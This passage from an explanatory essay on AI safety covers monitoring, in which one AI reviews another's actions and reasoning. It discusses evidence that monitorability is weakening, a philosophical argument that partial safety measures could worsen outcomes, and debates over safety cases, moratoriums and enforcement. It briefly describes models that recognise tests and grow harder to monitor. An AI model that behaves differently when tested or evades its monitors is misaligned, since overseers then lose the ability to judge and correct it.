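If tests become less informative, developers have to rely more on watching models in use. They commonly have one AI read another's actions and written reasoning and block anything dangerous. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties of models that make this monitoring possible and found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected. So growing capability could undermine several parts of a safety case at once, by making a model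 more dangerous, better at recognising tests and harder to monitor.

### Whether partial safety could make the outcome worse

Some philosophers think that imperfect safety measures might do more harm than good. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine someone watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks the onlooker for chalk. The chalk would improve her grip and take her higher, but she would still fall. A fall from higher up could kill her, so the onlooker should refuse.

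Their argument about AI has the same form:

1. AI will certainly have a safety failure, for example one that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power that AI can be expected to have when it first fails.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.
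5. People should therefore not provide AI safety measures.

Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle because the conclusion seems implausible. The conclusion does not apply to every safety measure. Sterilising a scalpel, for instance, does not lead to more dangerous scalpels. Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply and find problems with all three.

Optimists expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows, so that AI may never fail badly. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people and devices. It also gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, because it demands ever more precision, while causing damage demands none. They accept that AI could help with safety, but argue that its power to protect and its power to harm would fluctuate, and that once both were large, even a brief lapse in protection could be disastrous.

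Other safety measures would mitigate the damage from a failure, as a net does below a climber. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing a drug against a virus that an AI is about to release. But they warn that mitigation may change when failures happen. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before AI fails. A failure in year 5 would do 25 units of damage. If mitigation instead made failure equally likely in year 1 or year 9, the average time to failure would still be five years, but the average damage would rise to 41 units.

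The last group, whom Cappelen and colleagues call holists, look beyond the first failure. A holist might argue that a serious accident would teach people more than a minor one, or that AI's benefits outweigh the eventual disaster. A holist who thinks the disaster is coming anyway might want to prevent smaller ones in the meantime. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their argument applies again to each new climb, and that nobody knows whether the benefits would be large enough. They add that the disaster is not certain, and that AI that seemed safe might attract more money and bring the disaster sooner.

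The argument does not require failure to be certain. If the first failure would kill 10,000 people without safety measures and a million with them, the measures would have to prevent failure more than 99 percent of the time to save lives on average. Measures that worked 90 percent of the time would increase the expected number of deaths.

The argument is weaker when it compares only first failures. A climber who falls has to start again from the ground. After an AI accident, developers would still have their models, chips and knowledge, so they would resume from the level they had already reached. Withholding safety measures would then cause an early disaster without preventing a later, larger one, unless the early disaster frightened people into stopping. Yampolskiy can't count on that, since he expects accidents to make people complacent.

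The warning applies best to safeguards that serve as permission to build something more dangerous. OpenAI's framework can work this way, because adequate safeguards allow the company to release a model it would otherwise hold back. But 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI will also stop training or withhold a release if the evidence of safety falls short. If developers followed both parts of such a rule, it would limit how dangerous their systems became. Cappelen and colleagues also allow that some safeguards could be better than chalk. Handles fixed to the rock would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she slipped, so they could be worth installing even if she climbed higher.

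### What each side would do

Yampolskiy told Fridman that "the only way to win this game is not to play it". He wants people to build narrow AI, which does one kind of task, instead of general superintelligence. According to the announcement of his 2024 book, people should be able to limit an AI, understand it and undo what it does. The announcement also recommends sorting AI into controllable and uncontrollable kinds, and considering limited moratoriums and partial bans.

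Engineers who rely on safety cases would let developers use an AI only for what the evidence supports. A case for an AI that writes code in an isolated environment would not cover the same AI running a company's network. A more capable version would need a new case, and nobody should use it without one. Engineers could also share Yampolskiy's preference for reversible steps. For example, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one whose weights it has published.

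On present evidence, both approaches would forbid a superintelligence. No developer could argue that a superintelligence is safe because its abilities are limited, and the other evidence of safety is too weak. The engineers would change their minds if that evidence improved, but Yampolskiy thinks it can never improve enough.

They also disagree about how to get that evidence. Engineers would build somewhat more capable systems and learn from each. If an AI crossed the dangerous threshold during training, as Yampolskiy suspects it might, a review before release would come too late. Requiring a safety case before training continues, as OpenAI proposes, would partly address this objection. But reviewers would then have to use what they know about weaker models to judge one that does not exist yet.

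Either approach would work only if somebody could enforce it. A moratorium that one capable company ignored would not prevent a superintelligence, and a company under pressure from rivals might accept its own weak safety case. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises on safeguards, but the company's leaders may reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. METR can publish its disagreement with a developer, but it cannot block a model the way the FAA can ground an aircraft.
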